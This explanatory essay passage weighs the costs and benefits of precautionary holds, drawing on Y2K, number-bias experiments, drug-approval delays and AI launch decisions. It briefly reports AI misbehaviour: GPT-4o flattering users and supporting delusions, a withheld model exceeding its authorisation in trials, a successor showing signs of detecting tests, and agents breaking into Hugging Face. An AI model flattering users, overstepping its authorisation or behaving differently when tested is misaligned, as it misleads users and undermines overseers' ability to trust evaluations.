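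Waiting also made the work cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that repairing a line of mainframe code cost an estimated $1 to $2 in 1996, and that better tools later cut that to a few pennies. Quiggin replies that if latecomers could do so well with other people's tools and information, Australia should have waited too. This is a good argument for one country, but somebody had to pay for the early work that latecomers relied on.

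The center also compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Cheaper tools could explain much of that gap, but probably not all of it.

Tests done before the new year are better evidence than the quiet night. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, to fail. According to the Senate committee, analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. This supports Quiggin's view that much of the alarm about equipment was misplaced. The case for repairing business software was stronger. Bob Hammersley, a senior IT manager at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, told Goodwin that without repairs the tills and crucial parts of the supply chain would have stopped. Hammersley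 had a reason to defend the spending, but a company could check such a claim by setting the clock forward on a copy of its system.

Quiggin accepted that the most critical systems needed vigorous repairs, but wanted organisations to fix most others only if they failed. That seems about right in hindsight, although a different mix of spending might have been just as good. The new year would have been quiet whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary, so it can't settle the question.

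This uncertainty can also protect wasteful precautions. Quiggin points out that anyone who recommended waiting risked being blamed for a failure, while supporters of comprehensive repairs could credit the repairs if nothing happened. A safety team can likewise credit its holds when nothing goes wrong, even if all of them were unnecessary.

### Some harm was observable, but nobody recorded it

Part of the uncertainty about Y2K arose simply because people who had seen faults did not report them. The Senate committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report them. On the international center's website, 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches, but the public had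 heard about almost none of them. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but Quiggin found that the 17-page official account of the programme contained no attempt to compare costs with benefits.

Nobody could observe what Sainsbury's tills would have done that January if they had not been repaired. But companies could have recorded which faults they found in testing, how serious they were and what the repairs cost.

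Medical researchers have to make a similar distinction. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a burglary survey. If 99% of a city's residents answer and none reports a burglary, burglaries are probably rare there. If only 10% answer, the same result is much weaker evidence. Likewise, a report of no incidents means more from an AI company that checks most conversations than from one that waits for complaints.

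The table applies this distinction to a held AI system.

| Event | Can anyone observe it? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The held version harms the public after a launch | No, because the launch did not happen | Forecasts that reviewers made before the decision |
| The held version misbehaves in tests | Yes | Number of failures, number of tries and the conditions |
| The developer repairs a fault | Yes | Results of the same tests before and after the repair |
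| The repaired version causes harm | Yes, if someone looks | Incidents, number of uses and how the company searched |
| Users cause harm with a rival's model instead | Partly, since it is hard to know who switched | Incidents at both companies and when they happened |

OpenAI could have given the public some of this information about GPT-6.1 Astra. If it had said, for example, that the model exceeded its authorisation in 40 of 1,000 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 10, outsiders would have known that the held model exceeded its authorisation four times as often in that test as the one already on sale. They still couldn't have calculated the harm prevented.

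## Does the side with the numbers win the decision?

Suppose a product manager tells a company's leaders that a hold will cost $168 million, and the head of safety says that the model's behaviour is worrying. Ideally, the leaders would weigh each claim by how much it matters and how reliable it is. But experiments suggest that people also give a claim extra weight simply because it is stated as a number.

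### Choices with a number on one side

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In the simplest, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and a better one. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of dollar signs, and 51.6% of them chose the better hotel. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, and only 33.0% of them chose it.

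The table gives the results of the eight main experiments. Each row follows one of the two options, and the numbers showed either where that option was stronger or where it was weaker.

| Choice | People compared | Chose it when numbers showed its strength | Chose it when numbers showed its weakness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
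| Conference site | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Engineer to promote | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Worker to hire, for a real bonus | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Park project, easy numbers | 998 | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
| Park project, awkward numbers | 1,001 | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 |
| Charity, US representative sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

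The promotion experiment is the most useful for thinking about safety reviews. Participants chose between an engineer who was more likely to advance and one who was more likely to stay. The researchers told them what each phrase meant, such as 95% for "almost certain", so the words carried the same information as the numbers. Another 1,000 people saw both qualities in the same form. Of these, 27.9% chose the engineer more likely to advance when both were in numbers, and 32.7% did when both were in words. That difference is not significant, which suggests that the distortion came from mixing words and numbers.

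Relying too much on numbers could also cost people money. In the hiring experiment, participants earned five cents for each trivia question their chosen worker had answered correctly. Scores in a maths game predicted trivia scores better than scores in a game about angles did. People who saw the angles scores as numbers relied on them too much and earned 6% less than people who saw the maths scores as numbers.

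Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easier to compare. When they replaced 75/100 with 51/68, the same fraction, the advantage of numbers disappeared. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to the bias, while their actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference. Executives who like figures may therefore be especially prone to it, although the researchers did not test executives deciding whether to release a product.

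In a typical row of the table, changing the format changed the choice of about one person in six. That is a large effect for something that should not matter, but most choices stayed the same. The participants made a single quick decision, with equally good information about both qualities. In a safety review, the possible harm often has no number because nobody knows how large it is, and it can be sensible to give less weight to a vaguer claim. The experiments show only that people probably give such claims too little weight.

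Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports that the researchers advise presenters who can't quantify one side of a choice to stress how large that side is. This might help a doctor explain what a treatment would do to a patient's quality of life. A safety team that followed this advice would have to be careful not to exaggerate.

### Voters who reward relief but not preparation

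Voters may not reward prevention even when it works well. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with votes in more than 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at how each county changed over time and allowed for national swings. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect.

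Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that adding 1% to preparation over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million, which is about $7.37 saved per dollar spent. Adding the savings in later cycles, with allowances for interest and wear, brings the total to about $15 per dollar. From the statistical uncertainty in the 0.105% alone, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $3 to $27. An extra dollar would also probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to tackle the most urgent projects first.

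Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, won no detectable votes, even though people could see the results. This gives more support to the explanation that voters ignored preparation because little of the money went to individuals than to the explanation that they couldn't see the damage it prevented. Healy and Malhotra suggest the latter as one possibility but could not test it directly. Only 0.4% of preparation spending went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would have rewarded prevention paid that way.

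Prevention can also get too much money. After 11 September 2001, the United States invested heavily in airport security, which every passenger can see. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may have encouraged politicians to spend too much on it. A recent disaster can make people value less visible precautions too, at least for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two surveys worded the question differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

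### Firms that reward the rescue

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman had carried out more than a dozen detailed case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries from oil to telecommunications. In most of them, the pressure to produce more immediately left people too little time to prevent later breakdowns.

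Managers found this hard to notice. In the paper's example, they need six more hours of productive work per week from each employee, so they press people to work harder. Employees find two of the hours by cutting breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. Output rises by six hours' worth, and the managers conclude that employees had been wasting six hours a week, three times the real amount. When machines start to fail months later, the managers blame the employees again and apply more pressure.

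People who rescue troubled projects get promoted, and one project leader admitted to having risen that way. In one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects and hoped that someone else's would be found first. An AI developer that cuts a week of testing could have the same problem, since it gains the week immediately and any fault appears later, perhaps in another team's work.

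Repenning and Sterman also describe companies that escaped. Du Pont, the chemicals company, had been spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant than the best firms in its industry, and its machines were running less of the time. At plants that adopted a planned maintenance programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7%. At an oil refinery BP owned in Lima, Ohio, costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

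Du Pont did not assign plants to the programme at random, so better managers may explain some of the difference. Still, pumps fail often enough for a company to count the failures before and after a change, and managers who see the count fall can reward the people responsible. A developer that has held back one or two advanced models has no similar before-and-after count for serious public harm.

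### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a vague worry when deciding whether to update GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the affair, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy here means pleasing users by flattering them, confirming their doubts or encouraging their anger and rash decisions.

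Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings and behaviour of a small number of people using the update with those of people using the old version, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

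OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later described the launch as "the wrong call".

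Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That seems right. The numbers were easy to compare, but flattery may also have inflated them, since people often like it and can rate a more flattering model higher. OpenAI was using approval both to train the model and to judge it, so an A/B test with ten times as many users could have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

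The testers' warning was also weaker than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had felt uneasy about most of those updates, it would have been reasonable to give their unease little weight.

We know the testers were right this time only because OpenAI released the update. If it had listened to them, the internal record would have shown good test scores, satisfied users and a delay, and the testers might have seemed overcautious.

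OpenAI changed its process afterwards. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It promised to do so based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

### Why the decisions of 2026 went the other way

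In 2026, concerns about behaviour held up much bigger launches. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown in August might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. In September, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

The cost of delay doesn't explain the change. OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update so minor that it did not announce it in advance, and it would probably have lost little by holding the update for a week. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a flagship launch. But the possible harm also looked smaller in 2025, because nobody involved seems to have expected a change of tone to matter much.

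The safety side had measurements in 2026, which is an important difference from 2025. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even before staff use it. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company could point to worse test results than the previous model's. If the promotion experiment is a good guide, quantifying both sides should remove much of the advantage the commercial side had in 2025.

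Recent incidents must also have made the danger easier to imagine. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and the company was under pressure from the public and its own staff. It had also promised after the GPT-4o affair to take behaviour more seriously. We can't tell from two decisions by one company how much each of these mattered. If the incidents were the main reason, OpenAI's willingness to hold models may fade over time, as concern about flood defences did in New Orleans, though it should last longer if the tests mattered more.

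Public cases are also a biased sample, because a developer that ignores a tester's unease has no reason to publish a post-mortem if nothing goes wrong.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it, and argues that they are unlikely to release an AI while they can see that such a problem is unsolved. They may well release one with an illegible problem, which is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Solving a legible problem can therefore remove the last obstacle to a release and leave less time to deal with the illegible ones. Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has little value or may even do harm, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

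Something like this could have happened with Astra. OpenAI withheld a version that failed tests, and seven weeks later released a successor that had passed but showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. But OpenAI reported those signs, so the problem was at least partly visible, and the fixes may have made the model safer in ordinary use.

Dai's argument also assumes that leaders will hold back a release because of the problems they can see. A company worried about its rivals might release a model despite a well-understood risk, in which case work on legible problems would not bring the release forward much. In the LessWrong comments on the essay, one reader complained that neither Dai nor the other commenters had given any concrete examples. The complaint is fair, although a problem that is hard to recognise will also be hard to illustrate. Without examples, leaders have no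 way to tell an important illegible problem from an imaginary one.

### How much evidence should a hold need?

The same difficulty arises in a dispute about AI regulation. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he argued that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep the existing rules until people understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

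Their reason is that the available evidence is biased. Some harms are much easier to study than others. Researchers can spot a model's openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but its subtler associations are harder to detect and remain after training has removed the remarks. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. And a disaster may have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch. Waiting for proof therefore favours inaction most strongly on the harms that people understand least.

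Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This is a good reason to be suspicious when an industry makes the same demand, but it doesn't show the demand is always wrong. With the millennium bug, people needed more evidence about embedded chips, and that evidence showed the danger was far smaller than experts had thought.

The opposite danger is that reviewers can justify any hold by citing a fear nobody has measured. In the earlier example, a week's delay costs the company $28 million, at $4 million a day. If the hold would prevent a $10 billion disaster, it is worth the cost when the chance of that disaster is above 0.28%. But if a worried reviewer imagines a $10 trillion disaster instead, a chance of about 3 in a million is enough. No test could show that the risk is below that level, so the reviewer could make the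 same case against every model. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of the chance of catastrophe from highly advanced AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to check them against.

Casper and colleagues offer a partial answer by distinguishing rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about the process they follow, such as requirements to assess risks, report incidents and keep records. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, but argue that it is a reason to introduce the second kind sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less. Critics worry that this information will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the information that heavier regulation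 was needed.

They are writing about laws, but a company could apply the same distinction to its own reviews. An indefinite hold needs strong evidence, while a tester's unease may be enough to justify a few more days of testing. OpenAI described its choice in April 2025 as whether to withhold the update based on subjective impressions alone. It could also have asked the testers what felt off, scored a few hundred of the update's conversations for that problem, and compared the scores with the old version's. To keep such a check from becoming an indefinite hold, the reviewers would have to say beforehand which results would let the update go ahead.

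## What is the "invisible graveyard" argument about drug approval, and does the evidence support it?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines may be sold in the United States. The economist Alex Tabarrok, a critic of the agency, uses the term "invisible graveyard" for patients who die waiting for it to approve a good drug. In his 2021 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More*, he recalls that for years only a few people, mostly libertarians, recognized these deaths.

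### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957, marketed as an unusually non-toxic sedative. In 1960 the FDA received an application to sell it in the United States, but the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she investigated reports that the drug damaged nerves. In 1961 news broke that it caused severe birth defects, and companies withdrew it around the world. Even Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, whose essay *Deadly Overcaution* (about 1990) attacks the FDA at length, accepts that Kelsey's decision largely spared Americans the thousands of birth defects that occurred elsewhere.

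Most prevented harm leaves no record, but thalidomide's effects in the more than 40 countries where companies had sold it showed roughly what approval would have done in America.

Kelsey had been worried about nerve damage, but the hold prevented a different harm that she did not know about. That was partly luck, but a reviewer who insists on settling one warning sign also gives others time to appear.

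Congress responded in 1962 by passing the Kefauver-Harris amendments, although the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on the high prices companies charged for new drugs that did little good. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubted that the bill would have passed without thalidomide. Before the amendments, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The amendments also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over trials on people and removed the time limit.

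The average review lengthened from seven months in 1962 to 30 months in 1967, according to Kazman, and took more than 32 months at the end of the 1980s.

British patients began to get new medicines before Americans did, a delay economists call *drug lag*. Among drugs that reached both countries, those introduced between 1962 and 1965 arrived in America six months earlier on average, but those introduced between 1966 and 1971 arrived in Britain 15 months earlier. The gap then widened. Of the 204 new drugs that reached America from 1977 to 1987, 114 were already on sale in Britain, and had been for more than five years on average. Of the 186 that reached Britain, only 41 were already on sale in America.

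### Why a regulator might be too cautious

A drug regulator can approve a drug that harms people, or it can reject or delay one that would have helped them. Both mistakes can kill, but the public usually finds out only about the harmful drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on the FDAReview website, gives the example of a boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television crews film him in hospital and reporters ask who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that it could have saved him.

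Officials therefore risk their careers by approving a bad drug but risk very little by delaying a good one. Critics conclude that even conscientious officials will ask for more evidence than is good for patients. In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), Tabarrok accepts that longer and bigger trials make drugs safer, but complains that decision-makers undercount the deaths caused by delay.

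Some of the best support for this account comes from inside the agency. Kazman quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who was "unable to find a single instance" of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. Schmidt said hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count, and he thought the message to FDA staff "could not be clearer".

In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team at the FDA was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If something went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

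Schmidt described the pressure on staff, but not how often they gave in to it. Miller described somebody giving in, but that is a single case, and he became a prominent critic of the agency. Drug companies know what a delay costs them and could supply more examples, but they have good reason not to antagonise the people who will review their next product.

FDAReview also argues that the mistake of approving a bad drug tends to get corrected. Patients fall ill, doctors complain, lawyers sue, and the drug comes off the market. Delaying a good drug prompts no such response, so the mistake can last for years. This is true, but thalidomide was on sale for about four years before it was withdrawn, and the harm it had done by then was permanent.

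### Beta blockers, AIDS and Covid-19

In the 1970s, specialists disagreed about whether patients had died because the FDA was slow to approve beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The agency took from 1967 to 1976 to approve a variety of them for reducing heart attacks. Donald Kennedy, then the FDA commissioner, defended the delay in 1978. Researchers had suspected that some beta blockers might cause tumours, so the agency had required long-term animal studies. Some of the drugs did look potentially dangerous, and Kennedy said waiting had spared patients the exposure.

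William Wardell, a leading scholar of drug regulation, replied that proper use of one beta blocker, practolol, could already be saving 10,000 American lives a year. He thought the harm from its side effects could be made trivial by comparison.

Kennedy had pointed to a harm that might have happened and Wardell to lives that might have been saved, but neither could name anyone affected. Wardell's evidence was better in one respect, because trials had shown that beta blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, while the evidence of a tumour risk came from animals. But practolol was an awkward example, because it damaged some patients' eyes and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell's figure of 10,000 also described what doctors could achieve in 1978, with evidence they did not have in 1967, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the length of the delay, as a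 reader of Kazman's essay might.

People with AIDS were harder to overlook. They knew what was killing them, followed the research and smuggled in drugs the FDA had not approved. In October 1988 they demonstrated outside the agency's headquarters, which Kazman describes as the first time the FDA's victims had confronted it as a group. The FDA had already reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days. It also began to let some patients use promising drugs before full approval and let individuals import unapproved ones. Kazman attributes this to gay political power and thinks patients with less organised support would have waited much longer. If Kazman is right, this supports the view that the agency responds to people who can make trouble for it.

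During the Covid-19 pandemic, almost everyone was waiting for a vaccine. In December 2020 Tabarrok posted a running count of Americans who had died since Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its vaccine, which at one point stood at 14,696. The count made the delay vivid, but it is not an estimate of the deaths the delay caused, because many of those people had already caught the virus when Pfizer applied, and a vaccine takes weeks to give good protection. Most of the harm came later, to people who caught Covid-19 while waiting for a dose they could have had sooner. The number of such people depends partly on whether vaccination was held back by a shortage of doses or by the wait for authorisation.

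The economist Casey Mulligan describes a harm that a death count misses. In *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), he argues that people who can't get a vaccine turn to substitutes, such as closing schools and cancelling medical appointments, which nobody has to prove safe or effective. A regulator can therefore insist on a very safe vaccine while the public does riskier things in its place.

### Counting deaths from delay

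Kazman wanted the government to publish an estimate of the lives lost during the review of each important drug. The method resembles the calculation of lost sales from a delayed product:

deaths from delay = years of delay × deaths per year × share the drug would prevent × share of patients who would take it

Kazman's first example is misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. The FDA estimated that those ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. The drug was reportedly 94% effective and its review took nine and a half months, so the formula gives about 7,400 to 14,900 deaths if every patient at risk would have taken it. He rounds this to between 8,000 and 15,000.

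He concedes that misoprostol might never reach everyone and that few people would have used it in its first months, but argues that without the review it would have reached its eventual level of use nine and a half months sooner. This addresses slow uptake but not low uptake. If only 10% of the patients at risk ever took the drug, the estimate falls to between 740 and 1,490. The 94% also refers to ulcers, and the ulcers the drug prevents may not be the ones that kill.

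Kazman also counts the whole review as avoidable delay. If a competent review of misoprostol needed six months, the FDA's slowness accounts for only three and a half months of the loss.

The estimate for streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, has a firmer basis because researchers had measured the drug's effect on deaths. About 700,000 Americans a year went to hospital with a heart attack, and 9% of them died there. Streptokinase cut those deaths by 18%, which would save about 11,000 lives a year, or 22,000 over the two-year review. Six months of that review came after the FDA's own advisers had recommended approval.

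The same advisers voted in May 1987 against another clot-dissolving drug, TPA. They accepted that it dissolved clots but wanted evidence that patients lived longer, and they were worried about strokes. Critics were outraged, because government researchers had stopped a trial comparing TPA with streptokinase. TPA had seemed so much better that the researchers thought it unethical to withhold it. The FDA approved TPA that November. In a footnote, Kazman mentions a newer study that cast doubt on whether TPA was any better than streptokinase. He takes this as proof that a federal agency should not be settling such questions. It also suggests that the advisers were right to want evidence on survival, since a drug can look much better at clearing arteries without saving more lives.

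### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to calculate whether the 1962 amendments had left consumers better off. He started with the number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs made from a single substance that nobody had marketed before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many there would have been without the new law, Peltzman assumed that companies introduce drugs to close a gap:

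new drugs in a year = k × (number companies want on the market − number already there)

The number companies want depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman put k at about two-thirds, so companies closed two-thirds of the gap each year. With later figures for prescriptions and spending on doctors, his equation predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He attributed the whole difference between 41 and the actual 16 to the amendments.

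Peltzman then valued the missing drugs by their *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most buyers would pay for a product and its price. He estimated from sales and prices that each year's new drugs had given buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year after it, a loss of $42 million a year. Since people go on using a drug for years, he treated the loss as permanent and discounted future years at 10%. That makes the total loss on each year's new drugs $42 million ÷ 0.10, or $420 million.

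But Congress had wanted fewer new drugs if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients would discover a useless drug by trying it, and its sales would fall. The new drugs of 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch, so he concluded that buyers had wasted very little. He also ran a test less favorable to the industry, using the American Medical Association's evaluations and resolving any doubt about a drug against the industry. The savings from the law were larger on this test but still smaller than the losses.

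After allowing for these adjustments and for weaker price competition, Peltzman compared the net effect to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year, or $250 million to $500 million annually. Mulligan notes that the President's annual economic report cited the paper as early as 1975, and later administrations used it to argue for deregulation.

Peltzman did not count deaths in the 1973 paper, so it does not estimate the size of the graveyard. He left out the law's effects on drug safety and wrote that the paper's method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, which matter most to this argument. He reported that his separate analysis of those drugs made the law look even worse.

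The step about useless drugs is also open to doubt. An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that doctors generally don't learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. Many patients get better anyway, so a useless drug can keep its reputation for years. Steady sales might then show only that doctors were still mistaken. Peltzman had a partial answer. The 16 drugs from 1960–62 that he had classed as doubtful lost about 13% of their market share a year, so at least some doctors were learning, although four of the 16 gained share.

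### Britain as a comparison

Peltzman's most vulnerable claim is that the law caused the entire fall in new drugs. The number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His equation accounts for that drop, but he estimated it from only 15 years of data.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), list several other things that changed at about the same time. Companies may have already found the easier drugs, and advances in science had made safety testing more thorough and more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs after 1962 even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

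To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared America with Britain. Companies in Britain faced the same scientific problems and the same fear of another thalidomide, but they did not have to prove that drugs worked until 1971. For each country, the researchers divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced there by the amount spent on research. The table sets each country's 1966–70 figure at 100.

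| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

By 1966–70, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen threefold anyway, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. Using more detailed calculations, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase.

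The bottom row gives further reason to blame regulation. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, its productivity fell by 58%, compared with 26% in America over the same period.

Britain is an imperfect comparison because it introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies developed many drugs with American buyers in mind, so American rules probably slowed them too. Both problems would make the estimated effect of the 1962 law too small. But the British figures before 1962 cover only two years. The law clearly mattered, but Peltzman was probably wrong to blame it for the whole shortfall in new drugs. If it caused only half, a rough proportional cut would reduce his 5–10% tax estimate to 2.5–5%.

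The comparison with Britain also tests whether the delays protected anyone. If they did, more drugs should have been withdrawn as unsafe in Britain, where patients got them earlier. A 1989 study that Kazman quotes found only a small difference between the two countries and concluded that this did not support the case for delay. But a count of withdrawn drugs gives thalidomide the same weight as a drug that injured a dozen people. A regulator could prevent a great deal of harm by stopping one drug like thalidomide in 30 years, and the count would hardly change.

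### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay the FDA fees and the agency commits to review deadlines. It promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for those it gives priority. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008).

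This let economists compare what patients gained from speed with what they lost in safety. Mulligan summarizes *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) as finding large gains for consumers and drug companies with little loss of safety. Philipson and Sun put the total gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

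The safety figure is deliberately pessimistic. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, estimated that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. It attributed to the Act the harm from every drug withdrawn since the Act began, and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody. Valuing each lost year at about $100,000 to $300,000 gives the range in dollars. Even the highest cost is below the lowest gain, though only by $1.4 billion.

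That is the strongest evidence that reviews before 1992 had been too slow, but it has two weaknesses. The upper limit on harm is based on withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The gains also include drug companies' profits, while the harm falls on patients, so the gains and harm to patients alone could be much closer to equal.

However, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers about to miss a deadline may stop asking questions too soon.

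The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the journal that July but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised figures: from 1993 to 2005 the FDA approved 88 drugs close to a deadline, and 15% of them (about 13) later had severe safety problems, such as those that lead to a "black box" warning on the label. Reclassifying a single drug would change that rate by more than a percentage point, so errors in the records matter a good deal.

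Another possible explanation is that reviewers may finish the easy cases early and take until the deadline over the doubtful drugs, which would have caused more trouble however long the review lasted. Either way, Carpenter's finding is compatible with Philipson's, because cutting 14 months from the average review could save many lives even if reviewers make worse decisions in the final weeks before a deadline. If they do, letting them extend difficult reviews by a month or two might solve the problem without going back to 33 months for every drug.

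### How much of the delay was a mistake?

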